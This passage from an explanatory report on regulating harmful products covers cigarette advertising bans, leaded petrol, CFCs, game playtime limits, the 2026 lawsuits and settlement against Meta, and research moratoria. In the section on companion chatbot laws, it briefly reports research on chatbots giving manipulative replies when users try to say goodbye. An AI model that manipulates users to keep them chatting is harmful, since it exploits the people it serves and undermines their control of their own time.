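The real companies were in a similar position. Six of them controlled over 99 percent of the market, and Doron argues that their advertisements mainly persuaded smokers to change brands. In July 1969 their spokesman, Joseph Cullman, told the Senate that they would withdraw all broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. The companies rejected the broadcasters' plan to phase the advertisements out over four years. The broadcasters had more to lose, about $220 million a year according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

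The cigarette companies also wanted to get anti-smoking commercials off the air. Since 1967, US regulators had required stations that advertised cigarettes to give free time to anti-smoking messages under the Fairness Doctrine, a rule for controversial subjects. The free time was worth about $50 million a year. Stations no longer had to provide it once cigarette commercials stopped.

Figures that the manufacturers reported show what happened next:

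| | 1970 | 1971 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio advertising | $217 million | $2 million | None |
| Other advertising | $97 million | $249 million | $307 million |
| Total advertising | $315 million | $252 million | $307 million |
| Cigarettes sold | 534 billion | 547 billion | 595 billion |
| Cigarettes sold per adult | 3,969 | 3,982 | 4,110 |

In the first year, the companies moved about 70 percent of their broadcast budget into other media such as newspapers, magazines and billboards, and saved the remaining $63 million (Doron gives $80 million). Doron puts their profit at about 1.5 cents a packet, so the $63 million, or 0.23 cents a packet, would have raised profit by about 15 percent if nothing else had changed. Saving the whole broadcast budget would have raised it by about 50 percent. In 1968 the stockbroker Smith Barney had forecast that a ban would raise earnings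 per share by between 25 and more than 60 percent, depending on the company. The spending on other media probably kept the actual gain well below that forecast.

The saving did not last. *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) notes that spending passed its old level within five years. On a broader measure that includes promotions, spending rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975, roughly in line with inflation, and then to $639 million in 1976, well ahead of inflation. The published version of the study attributes 74 percent of the rebound to how competition between the companies developed and 26 percent to learning. A ban on one form of competition may therefore give firms only a few years' relief before they get better at another.

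Smoking did not fall as Congress had hoped. Population growth among adults accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in cigarette sales between 1970 and 1974, but sales per adult also rose, after falling by about 1 percent a year since 1963. If that decline had continued, sales per adult would have been about 8 percent lower in 1974. Doron blames the loss of the anti-smoking commercials and the milder brands, which led people to smoke more. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but there is no comparison group to show how much Americans would have smoked without the ban.

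Other research supports the idea that companies advertised mostly to compete for existing smokers. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand but stimulated competition before the ban. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stay with their usual brand after the ban. That would have made it harder for a new company to enter the market, which Doron counts as another benefit to the six companies. In a theoretical model by the economist Massimo Motta, a ban is more likely to raise profits when advertising does little to expand total demand. A ban can also increase smoking in the model, because it makes brands seem more alike, which pushes prices down.

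A ban on autoplay could enrich companies in the same way. The ban would do more for the public if autoplay takes time from sleep, not just from other apps. Congress could have banned cigarette commercials and made the industry pay to keep the anti-smoking ones on air, an idea the FTC was reportedly considering in 1979.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at GM, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful ones. Refiners that left it out risked selling inferior fuel. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The bans ended after a government committee reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for them. The committee asked for further research, and for the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of it.

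Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, reports that doctors had warned of the danger of leaded petrol nearly a century earlier. Rob De Jong of the UN Environment Programme told UNEP's website that the fuel was "a huge mistake from the start", though perhaps nobody realised it then. The deaths of 1924 proved only that the concentrated additive could kill people who handled it. Strong evidence about everyone else came in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The first lasting US limits came in 1973, 49 years after the deaths but only eight years after Patterson's estimate.

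Rules about other pollutants were decisive in getting lead out of petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required such large cuts in exhaust gases that carmakers fitted catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so from 1975 most new cars needed unleaded petrol. Refiners therefore had to supply it, and carmakers wanted it widely available. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and 1991.

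Other countries took much longer. The United States, China and India had stopped using leaded petrol in cars by 2002, when UNEP began a campaign to end it everywhere. Most of Africa had stopped by 2006 and most of the Asia-Pacific region by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. Algeria used up the last supplies in July 2021. UNEP estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol in cars worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

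### Why the ozone treaty worked quickly

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators and propel the contents of spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it lobbied for a delay of two or three years.

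American consumers turned against CFC sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978, but European producers kept making them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) estimate in *There's Money in the Air* that US manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the global market as a result. This is a rare estimate of what producers lose when one country acts alone.

The effort then stalled for several years, even though chemists had found possible substitutes. DuPont identified the leading one in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But it cost more than CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy it while CFCs remained legal. New studies also lowered the predicted ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

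In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Fearing strict US rules, DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. CFCs had become a low-profit business, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Customers could afford this because a refrigerator contained so little CFC. If a $600 refrigerator used $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute costing eight times as much would add $14, or just over 2 percent, to the price.

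Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. They signed before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole, though the proof came within months. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out, with a fund to help developing countries. The treaty now has 198 parties. Wikipedia's *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and some decades later over Antarctica.

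DuPont supported the treaty partly for commercial reasons, and it insisted that the terms give European rivals no advantage. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* quotes the policy scholar Adil Najam, who thinks the market leaders also wanted protection from new producers in countries such as China and India. But DuPont's gains were limited, because Congress taxed the extra profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed neither CFCs nor these substitutes. Some substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which a 2016 amendment to the treaty now limits.

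### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

A good substitute seems to have helped most when existing producers could profit from selling it. DuPont could replace CFCs with a more expensive product, and refiners could sell unleaded petrol to the same drivers. Cigarette companies had no safer product that smokers liked as much, though low-tar brands let them appear to have one. The years when progress on CFCs stalled suggest that a substitute is not enough on its own, since DuPont had one for a decade before the threat of regulation made it worth producing.

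A deal is easier to negotiate and enforce when there are few producers. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, whereas Britain's inspectors had to watch thousands of mills. But six companies controlled the US cigarette market, and a single company supplied most of the lead additive for gasoline for decades. These companies fought regulation and paid for research that favored them. A concentrated industry can act quickly to support rules or to resist them, depending on which is more profitable.

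People also need to see the cause of the harm. The public knew that tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads each year, but GM blamed drivers and roads, and car design went unregulated until 1966. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so the link was harder to see. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of an ozone "hole" alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline could not have.

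Reliable measurement helped to establish the harm and enforce the rules. CFC makers reported their production through a trade association, and scientists could independently measure CFCs in the atmosphere. By contrast, factory inspectors at first had no birth records to verify children's ages, industry scientists dominated research on lead, and machine tests of cigarette tar misled smokers for decades.

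By these standards, the outlook for regulating addictive apps is mixed. A company can easily build the same app without autoplay, but it would expect to earn less, and researchers still dispute how much harm such features do. Frontier AI has few producers, and profit can persuade its makers, as it persuaded DuPont, but nobody has yet found a proven safe design that they could sell instead. Regulators who want an AI company to act as DuPont did would have to make safety profitable, for example by requiring safeguards that one developer already has and its rivals lack.

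### The cases that nobody writes up

All five industries ended up under rules that reduced the harm, but these cases make regulation look more reliable than it is, because historians write less about products that governments never controlled. Suppose 20 industries sold something harmful and governments successfully regulated five of them. If historians wrote about all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, 63 percent of the recorded cases would be successes, even though the true success rate was 25 percent.

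Hindsight distorts the timelines too. The warnings of 1784, 1924 and 1974 look like good evidence partly because later research confirmed them. At the time, officials also heard warnings that turned out to be wrong, such as those about comic books, and could not always tell which were right. A government that acted quickly enough to ban leaded petrol in 1925 might also have banned some harmless products.

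The slow periods within each case offer a partial remedy, because they show the same product when regulation failed. Leaded petrol remained in use for half a century until independent measurements and catalytic converters arrived. Efforts to control CFCs stalled until the ozone hole revived the threat of regulation. These comparisons are more informative than a list of successes, but several things changed at once each time, and five industries are too few to determine which change mattered most.

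## Have laws and lawsuits changed addictive digital products?

Games and social media produce usage records, so researchers can sometimes check whether a rule worked. Governments have tried access rules, which limit who may use a product or when, and design rules, which require changes to the product. Access rules are older, and they have removed children's accounts more reliably than they have reduced children's use.

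### Limits on playing time

In November 2011 South Korea barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 am. Game companies enforced the ban by checking identity numbers, so a child could get around it with a parent's number. The ban also left out most phone games, just as many players were moving to phones. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy* (Choi et al., 2018) compared several years of national surveys of teenagers and found no practically meaningful fall in internet use.

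The ban unintentionally kept South Korean children from playing Minecraft, a children's game. In 2021 Microsoft moved players to an account system that, because of the ban, accepted only adults in South Korea. That August the government announced that it would repeal the ban, which ended on 1 January 2022. Parents can still ask game companies to block a child during hours the parents choose.

China went further, limiting under-18s from late 2019 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and banning play between 10 pm and 8 am. From 2021 it allowed them only one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) examined more than 7 billion hours of play recorded by a games industry company. The study defined heavy play as more than four hours a day,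 six days a week. After the 2019 rule, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance that anything less than a doubling was too small to matter, so they reported no meaningful change.

The study's records did not include players' ages, so it could have missed a large drop in play among children. If children made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule stopped every one of them, heavy play would fall by only 20 percent, and growth among adults could hide that. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4 percent in September 2020 to 0.7 percent a year later. But Tencent was counting accounts registered to minors, so a child who borrowed a grandparent's account counted as an adult. The two results are compatible if many children gave up their own accounts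 and some kept playing on other people's.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, said platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

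The total comes to nearly two accounts for each of Australia's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. Many children had several accounts, and some were probably idle, so the total doesn't show how many children left or how much less time they spent online. Children can also still watch YouTube without logging in. Autoplay works when they do, but parental controls tied to their accounts don't.

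In principle, a minimum age could free children from the product market trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described, because a whole class would have to leave at once. It also applies to all the main platforms, so none of them loses children to another by complying. Both advantages depend on most children leaving. If half the class gets past the age checks, the other half will feel left out. eSafety has commissioned researchers to follow thousands of children and their families for at least two years and ask about things like sleep as well as accounts.

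### Rules about design

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the children's code, took full effect in September 2021. It applies data protection law to online services that children are likely to use. Its standards include high privacy settings by default, and it discourages companies from using children's data to keep them online longer.

Several companies changed their products in the weeks before the deadline. YouTube turned autoplay off by default for teenagers. TikTok stopped sending notifications after 9 pm to users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 pm to those aged 16 and 17. Instagram made new accounts private by default for younger teenagers. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The yearly number peaked at 42 in 2021.

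The companies made some of these changes worldwide, although they could have built a separate British version cheaply. They may have wanted to prevent similar laws elsewhere. US senators were also pressing them about children in 2021, so the code probably wasn't the only cause. Counting the changes also gives a new default for every teenager the same weight as a tool that hardly anyone opens.

The EU's fastest success involved a new feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded users for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August, 105 days after the case opened, it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. As Collingridge would have predicted, the change was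 easy because few users and little revenue depended on the feature yet.

The Commission's case against TikTok's main app has been much slower. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and issued a preliminary finding two years later. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out endless scrolling, add effective breaks (including at night), and change its recommendations. TikTok disputes the finding and can answer it or offer commitments before the Commission decides on a fine. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover many more companies, but it has not changed any products yet because the European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it.

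Some US states have passed laws restricting the feed itself. A 2024 California law requires a parent's consent before platforms can show minors an "addictive feed", meaning one that selects posts using data about the user. A trade group sued, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. New York passed a similar law in June 2024, but it could not take effect until the state's attorney general had written detailed rules, and the draft rules took 15 months.

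Both states also regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, makes companies remind people at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind minors to take breaks and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. An early draft of the California law also restricted unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that part. A reminder every three hours would do little about the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied, because those appear when a user says goodbye, often after a much shorter chat.

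### How features became defects

US plaintiffs focus on design partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of what its users post. A family that sues Instagram over another user's videos about extreme dieting is therefore likely to lose. The plaintiffs in the addiction cases instead sued over things the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds, autoplay, like counts and weak age checks. They compared these features to faulty brakes, which make a car dangerous wherever it is driven.

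Judges accepted this argument only in part. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, ruled that product liability law did not fit social media but allowed claims for negligence, which would leave jurors to decide whether the companies had been careless. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled on each feature separately. She let families sue over poor parental controls and age checks but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of default time limits.

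The companies also rely on the First Amendment, which limits government power over speech. Choosing and arranging posts can count as speech, as a newspaper's choice of front page does. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) argues that nobody would get addicted to an endless feed of paint drying, so the harm must come from the content.

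That example shows that a feature needs appealing content to hold attention, but not that the feature makes no difference. In the Netflix experiment, turning autoplay off reduced viewing even though the programmes stayed the same. The objection is harder to answer for recommendation algorithms, because they work by choosing content.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Case | What happened |
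|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta | A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties |
| 25 March | A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | A jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million |
| 9 June | Same Los Angeles case | The judge refused to overturn the verdict |
| July | Same Los Angeles case | Meta appealed |
| July | A Florida teenager's test case | He settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta |
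| 6 August | New Mexico against Meta | The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million more and change its apps |
| 18 August | States against Meta, Oakland | The trial opened in federal court |
| 26 August | Same Oakland case | Meta settled with 48 states |
| Late October to early November | Two more teenagers' test cases, Los Angeles | Meta and then Snap settled, so no jury decided them |

The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts came a day apart. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said they ended the technology companies' "free rein to addict and harm children". The New Mexico case covered more than addiction. Its jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its apps.

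A Los Angeles judge refused to throw out the verdict against Meta and Google, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta then appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The appeal matters beyond the $6 million because it could settle whether a jury may hold a company liable for features like these.

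No later plaintiff's case has reached a verdict. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Florida teenager dropped his case days before trial. The next two test plaintiffs, known as S.J. and K.D.B., had started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on other platforms at about 9. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. after jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled within days, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The first school district chosen for a trial had already settled with all the companies. Thousands of other lawsuits were still pending, and the only verdict on an individual's addiction available to guide them was under appeal.

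### A judge who would not single out Meta

New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Facebook and Instagram to factories, and the psychological harm to children to pollution. Unlike pollution, much of this harm falls on the product's own users, but families, schools and the state also bear some of it. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that $420 million of the fund is for treatment.

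Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, hidden like counts and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. He did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendations. One reason, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), was that Meta's rivals use the same features, so restricting only Meta would harm the company. He was also concerned about Section 230 and the First Amendment.

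This argument from competitive pressure is fair to Meta, but TikTok and YouTube could make it in later cases. If every judge accepted it, no court would restrict a feature that the whole industry uses. A legislature can avoid this problem by binding all the companies at once.

### A settlement that depends on rivals

The Oakland trial was a test involving four of the states that had sued Meta (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). It lasted just over a week, and Meta settled the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. The company admitted no wrongdoing. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*). The court entered the judgment the day Meta settled, so the company's deadlines run from 27 August (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens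 from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*).

The states and Meta dealt with competition by making the main terms stricter if other platforms join. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the time limits, and Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* breaks down the payment:

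| Term for users under 18 | Meta alone | If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, Instagram and Facebook combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Meta's payment to the states over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | $17.1 billion |

Meta puts the maximum at $18 billion. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. Meta must also hide like counts from minors, stop notifications at night and during school hours, and interrupt long sessions with pauses. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

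Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same measures, arguing that teenagers who meet a limit on one app "simply move to another". Meta would owe $5 billion more if they agreed. The extra $5 billion would be worth paying if Meta expected to lose more than $500 million a year, on average, by being the only company with limits. Meta might also have made the appeal to improve its image, expecting the others to refuse. Its claim about teenagers has some support, since people who left Instagram in the 2020 election experiment shifted all the time they saved to other apps.

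The settlement contains terms that the states might not have gotten from a judge or a legislature, because a company can agree to restrictions that the government could not impose on it. The appeals court had blocked California from requiring platforms to hide like counts by default, and Gonzalez Rogers had refused to let families sue over missing time limits. But a settlement sets no legal precedent, so this one does not oblige TikTok to do anything.

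Most of the terms limit when and how long teenagers use the apps but leave the apps themselves largely unchanged. Teenagers have to turn off autoplay themselves and ask for a feed without personalised recommendations. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who was the trial's first witness, compared the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. He preferred the section on age checks because it sets measurable goals and requires independent tests, according to ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026).

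The two-hour limit will hardly affect a typical user, though it could matter a great deal to the heaviest ones. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending 4.8 hours a day on social media, but less than one of those hours on Instagram. New Mexico, which won its case, has a looser limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

### Do payments this large change incentives?

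Cobb (2026) asks in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* whether the settlement is a wake-up call or a cost of doing business. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. The guaranteed payment of $12.1 billion averages $1.21 billion a year over ten years, which is 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The settlement concerns American teenagers and children, so revenue from those users is a better comparison than total revenue. Raffoul and colleagues (2023), in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth*, estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from users under 18 in 2022. The guaranteed payment takes about a quarter of that revenue each year, which is too much to dismiss as a routine expense.

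Even so, a large payment for past conduct does not necessarily make a company design its products differently. Meta owes the $12.1 billion whether or not it makes its feed less absorbing next year. In the autoplay game, a firm that had to pay 50 for what it did last year would still earn more this year with autoplay than without it. The payment would change the firm's choice only if the firm expected to have to pay again for continuing to use autoplay.

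Meta has some reason to expect large liability from these lawsuits. If 3,000 plaintiffs each had a one-in-four chance of winning $6 million, the defendants' expected cost would be $4.5 billion, and each newly injured teenager would add to it. But a platform that settles test cases one at a time avoids jury verdicts that would show what the remaining cases are worth. A successful appeal in Los Angeles could also remove much of the financial risk.

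The possible loss in Oakland probably influenced Meta more than either of the spring verdicts did. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports projections that the states could claim more than $1 trillion, when Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion. A 2 percent chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion, so Meta could have preferred to pay $18 billion even if it thought its defence was very strong. DuPont likewise changed its position on CFCs when it feared strict rules, before any were imposed.

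In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, its largest penalty of the year, for misleading users about privacy and hate speech. The sum is twice the amount guaranteed in the 48-state settlement. The case arose from the use of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, not from addictive design, and Meta says it will appeal. The penalty therefore gives other companies a reason to be careful about what they tell users but little reason to change their feeds.

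### Evidence that a rule reduced harm

Regulators and companies mostly publish numbers that are easy to collect, such as how many accounts were closed or how many hours people spent on a product. To find out whether a rule reduced harm, researchers would have to measure teenagers' sleep, mood and schoolwork before and after it took effect, and compare those it covered with similar teenagers it did not cover.

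The Meta settlement's limits end when a user turns 18, so researchers could test their effects by comparing people a month short of their eighteenth birthday with people a month past it, who are alike in most other ways. If the younger group slept more, and no such gap had existed before the settlement, the limits would be the likely reason. The method would work less well for lasting damage, since both groups spent most of their teenage years under the old rules. Comparing states would be less convincing, because only two are outside the settlement and one of them, New Mexico, has its own court order.

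Researchers would also have to report results for heavy users separately. If the two-hour limit affects only one teenager in ten, and those teenagers sleep 30 minutes longer once it applies, the average for all teenagers rises by only 3 minutes. An average could also hide harm to a small group, such as isolated teenagers who lose touch with friends they know only online.

The settlement's auditor will have wide access to information at Meta, but Meta's records alone would not be enough. They would show a teenager leaving Instagram at the two-hour limit, but not whether she then opened TikTok or went to bed. Many of those teenagers go next to TikTok or YouTube, which have their own records. Data from teenagers' own phones would help, as phone data did in the election experiment.

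## What past moratoria on research and technology achieved

Meta's apps stayed in use throughout the lawsuits over their design. Under a moratorium, by contrast, people stop an activity before settling the rules for it. Scientists or governments have tried moratoria on gene splicing, research on dangerous viruses, nuclear tests, genetically modified crops and human embryo editing.

### Recombinant DNA

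In 1973 researchers in California put frog DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it. Biologists call DNA joined from different sources recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and spread among people. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment in their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that the risks were "potential rather than demonstrated".

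Nobody inspected laboratories, but Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many disagreed with it. Both helped organise the meeting that followed, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Scientists also had little to gain from cheating, since academics earn credit by publishing, and publication would have exposed the breach.

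In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. Their main principle was that precautions should match the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
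| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria | Air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to the public | Air locks, showers, treated waste, and bacteria tested to confirm that they cannot spread |

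Some experiments remained off limits, including work with genes from the most dangerous germs. The meeting also produced a plan to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In mid-1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them in late 1978, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer report that scientists had by then done millions of them without any documented harm to public health.

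### Foresight, or an easy case?

Berg and Singer present Asilomar as a model of foresight. Scientists acted before anyone was hurt, accepted strict rules while they knew little, and loosened them as they learned more. This is a good answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because a rule that is easy to relax does less damage if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But the danger seems to have been largely imaginary, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have contained a real danger.

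The scientists also had their own research to protect. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda, and Congress never passed a law restricting the research.

A less flattering reading is that restraint was easy because little money was at stake. No company was selling a product made with recombinant DNA in 1974, and most of the researchers relied on public grants. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that commerce was closer than this suggests. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt. The two inventors named on the application, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter asking others to wait.

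Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and several teams were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researcher's team discovered the breach but kept studying the resulting bacteria before later destroying them. Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells.

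Yi's evidence strengthens the second reading in one respect. A patent application could go ahead during the halt, so Stanford and Boyer lost little by waiting seven months. Teams became less willing to comply once complying could make them lose a valuable race.

Companies did not always want weaker rules, though. The NIH guidelines did not bind private firms, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976 and asked a board of residents to recommend safeguards. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) finds that biotechnology companies came to value local rules because investors feared that angry neighbours might otherwise block a laboratory after it was built. About 90 communities around Boston had adopted rules by 2024, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Much of the cluster's growth is due to Harvard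 and MIT, but the rules evidently did not prevent it.

### Viruses that could start a pandemic

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities. In 2012 two teams published experiments on making bird flu spread between mammals, and in 2014 U.S. government laboratories had a series of accidents. That October, the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals.

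From the start, the pause excluded privately funded work, and agencies could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The U.S. government (2014) explained that it had stopped work under contracts but could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The NIH asked the leaders of 18 projects to assess whether the pause applied to their own work. The pause eventually affected 21 projects, 10 of which won exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

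Officials planned to finish a new policy in less than a year, but the pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. In that time, a federal advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits, and the National Academies held two public meetings. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, one of the new review process's eight criteria was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that researchers could always meet this criterion by choosing a narrow enough question. For example, only the dangerous experiment can show whether one particular flu strain can evolve to spread among ferrets.

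Between 2017 and 2024 the reviewers considered only four projects. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, shows that they approved two with changes and rejected the risky parts of the other two. The process therefore changed every project that reached it, but funding agencies chose which ones to refer.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function work and sends borderline proposals to an independent review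 body. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements from those who say theirs does not. Scientists who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Research institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and officials say closing this gap would require a new law. The 2025 order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review body is in place. This is the second US pause on this research and, like the first, it has lasted longer than planned.

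### The nuclear test halt

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts how the Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958 and the other two agreed to join that autumn. All three rushed through more tests in September and October. During the halt, they negotiated over a permanent ban, arguing mainly about how to detect cheating.

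Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect even small explosions in the air and 90 percent of underground explosions above five kilotons. Smaller underground tests looked like earthquakes, so the US wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check about a fifth of the unexplained tremors, but the Soviet Union offered three at most.

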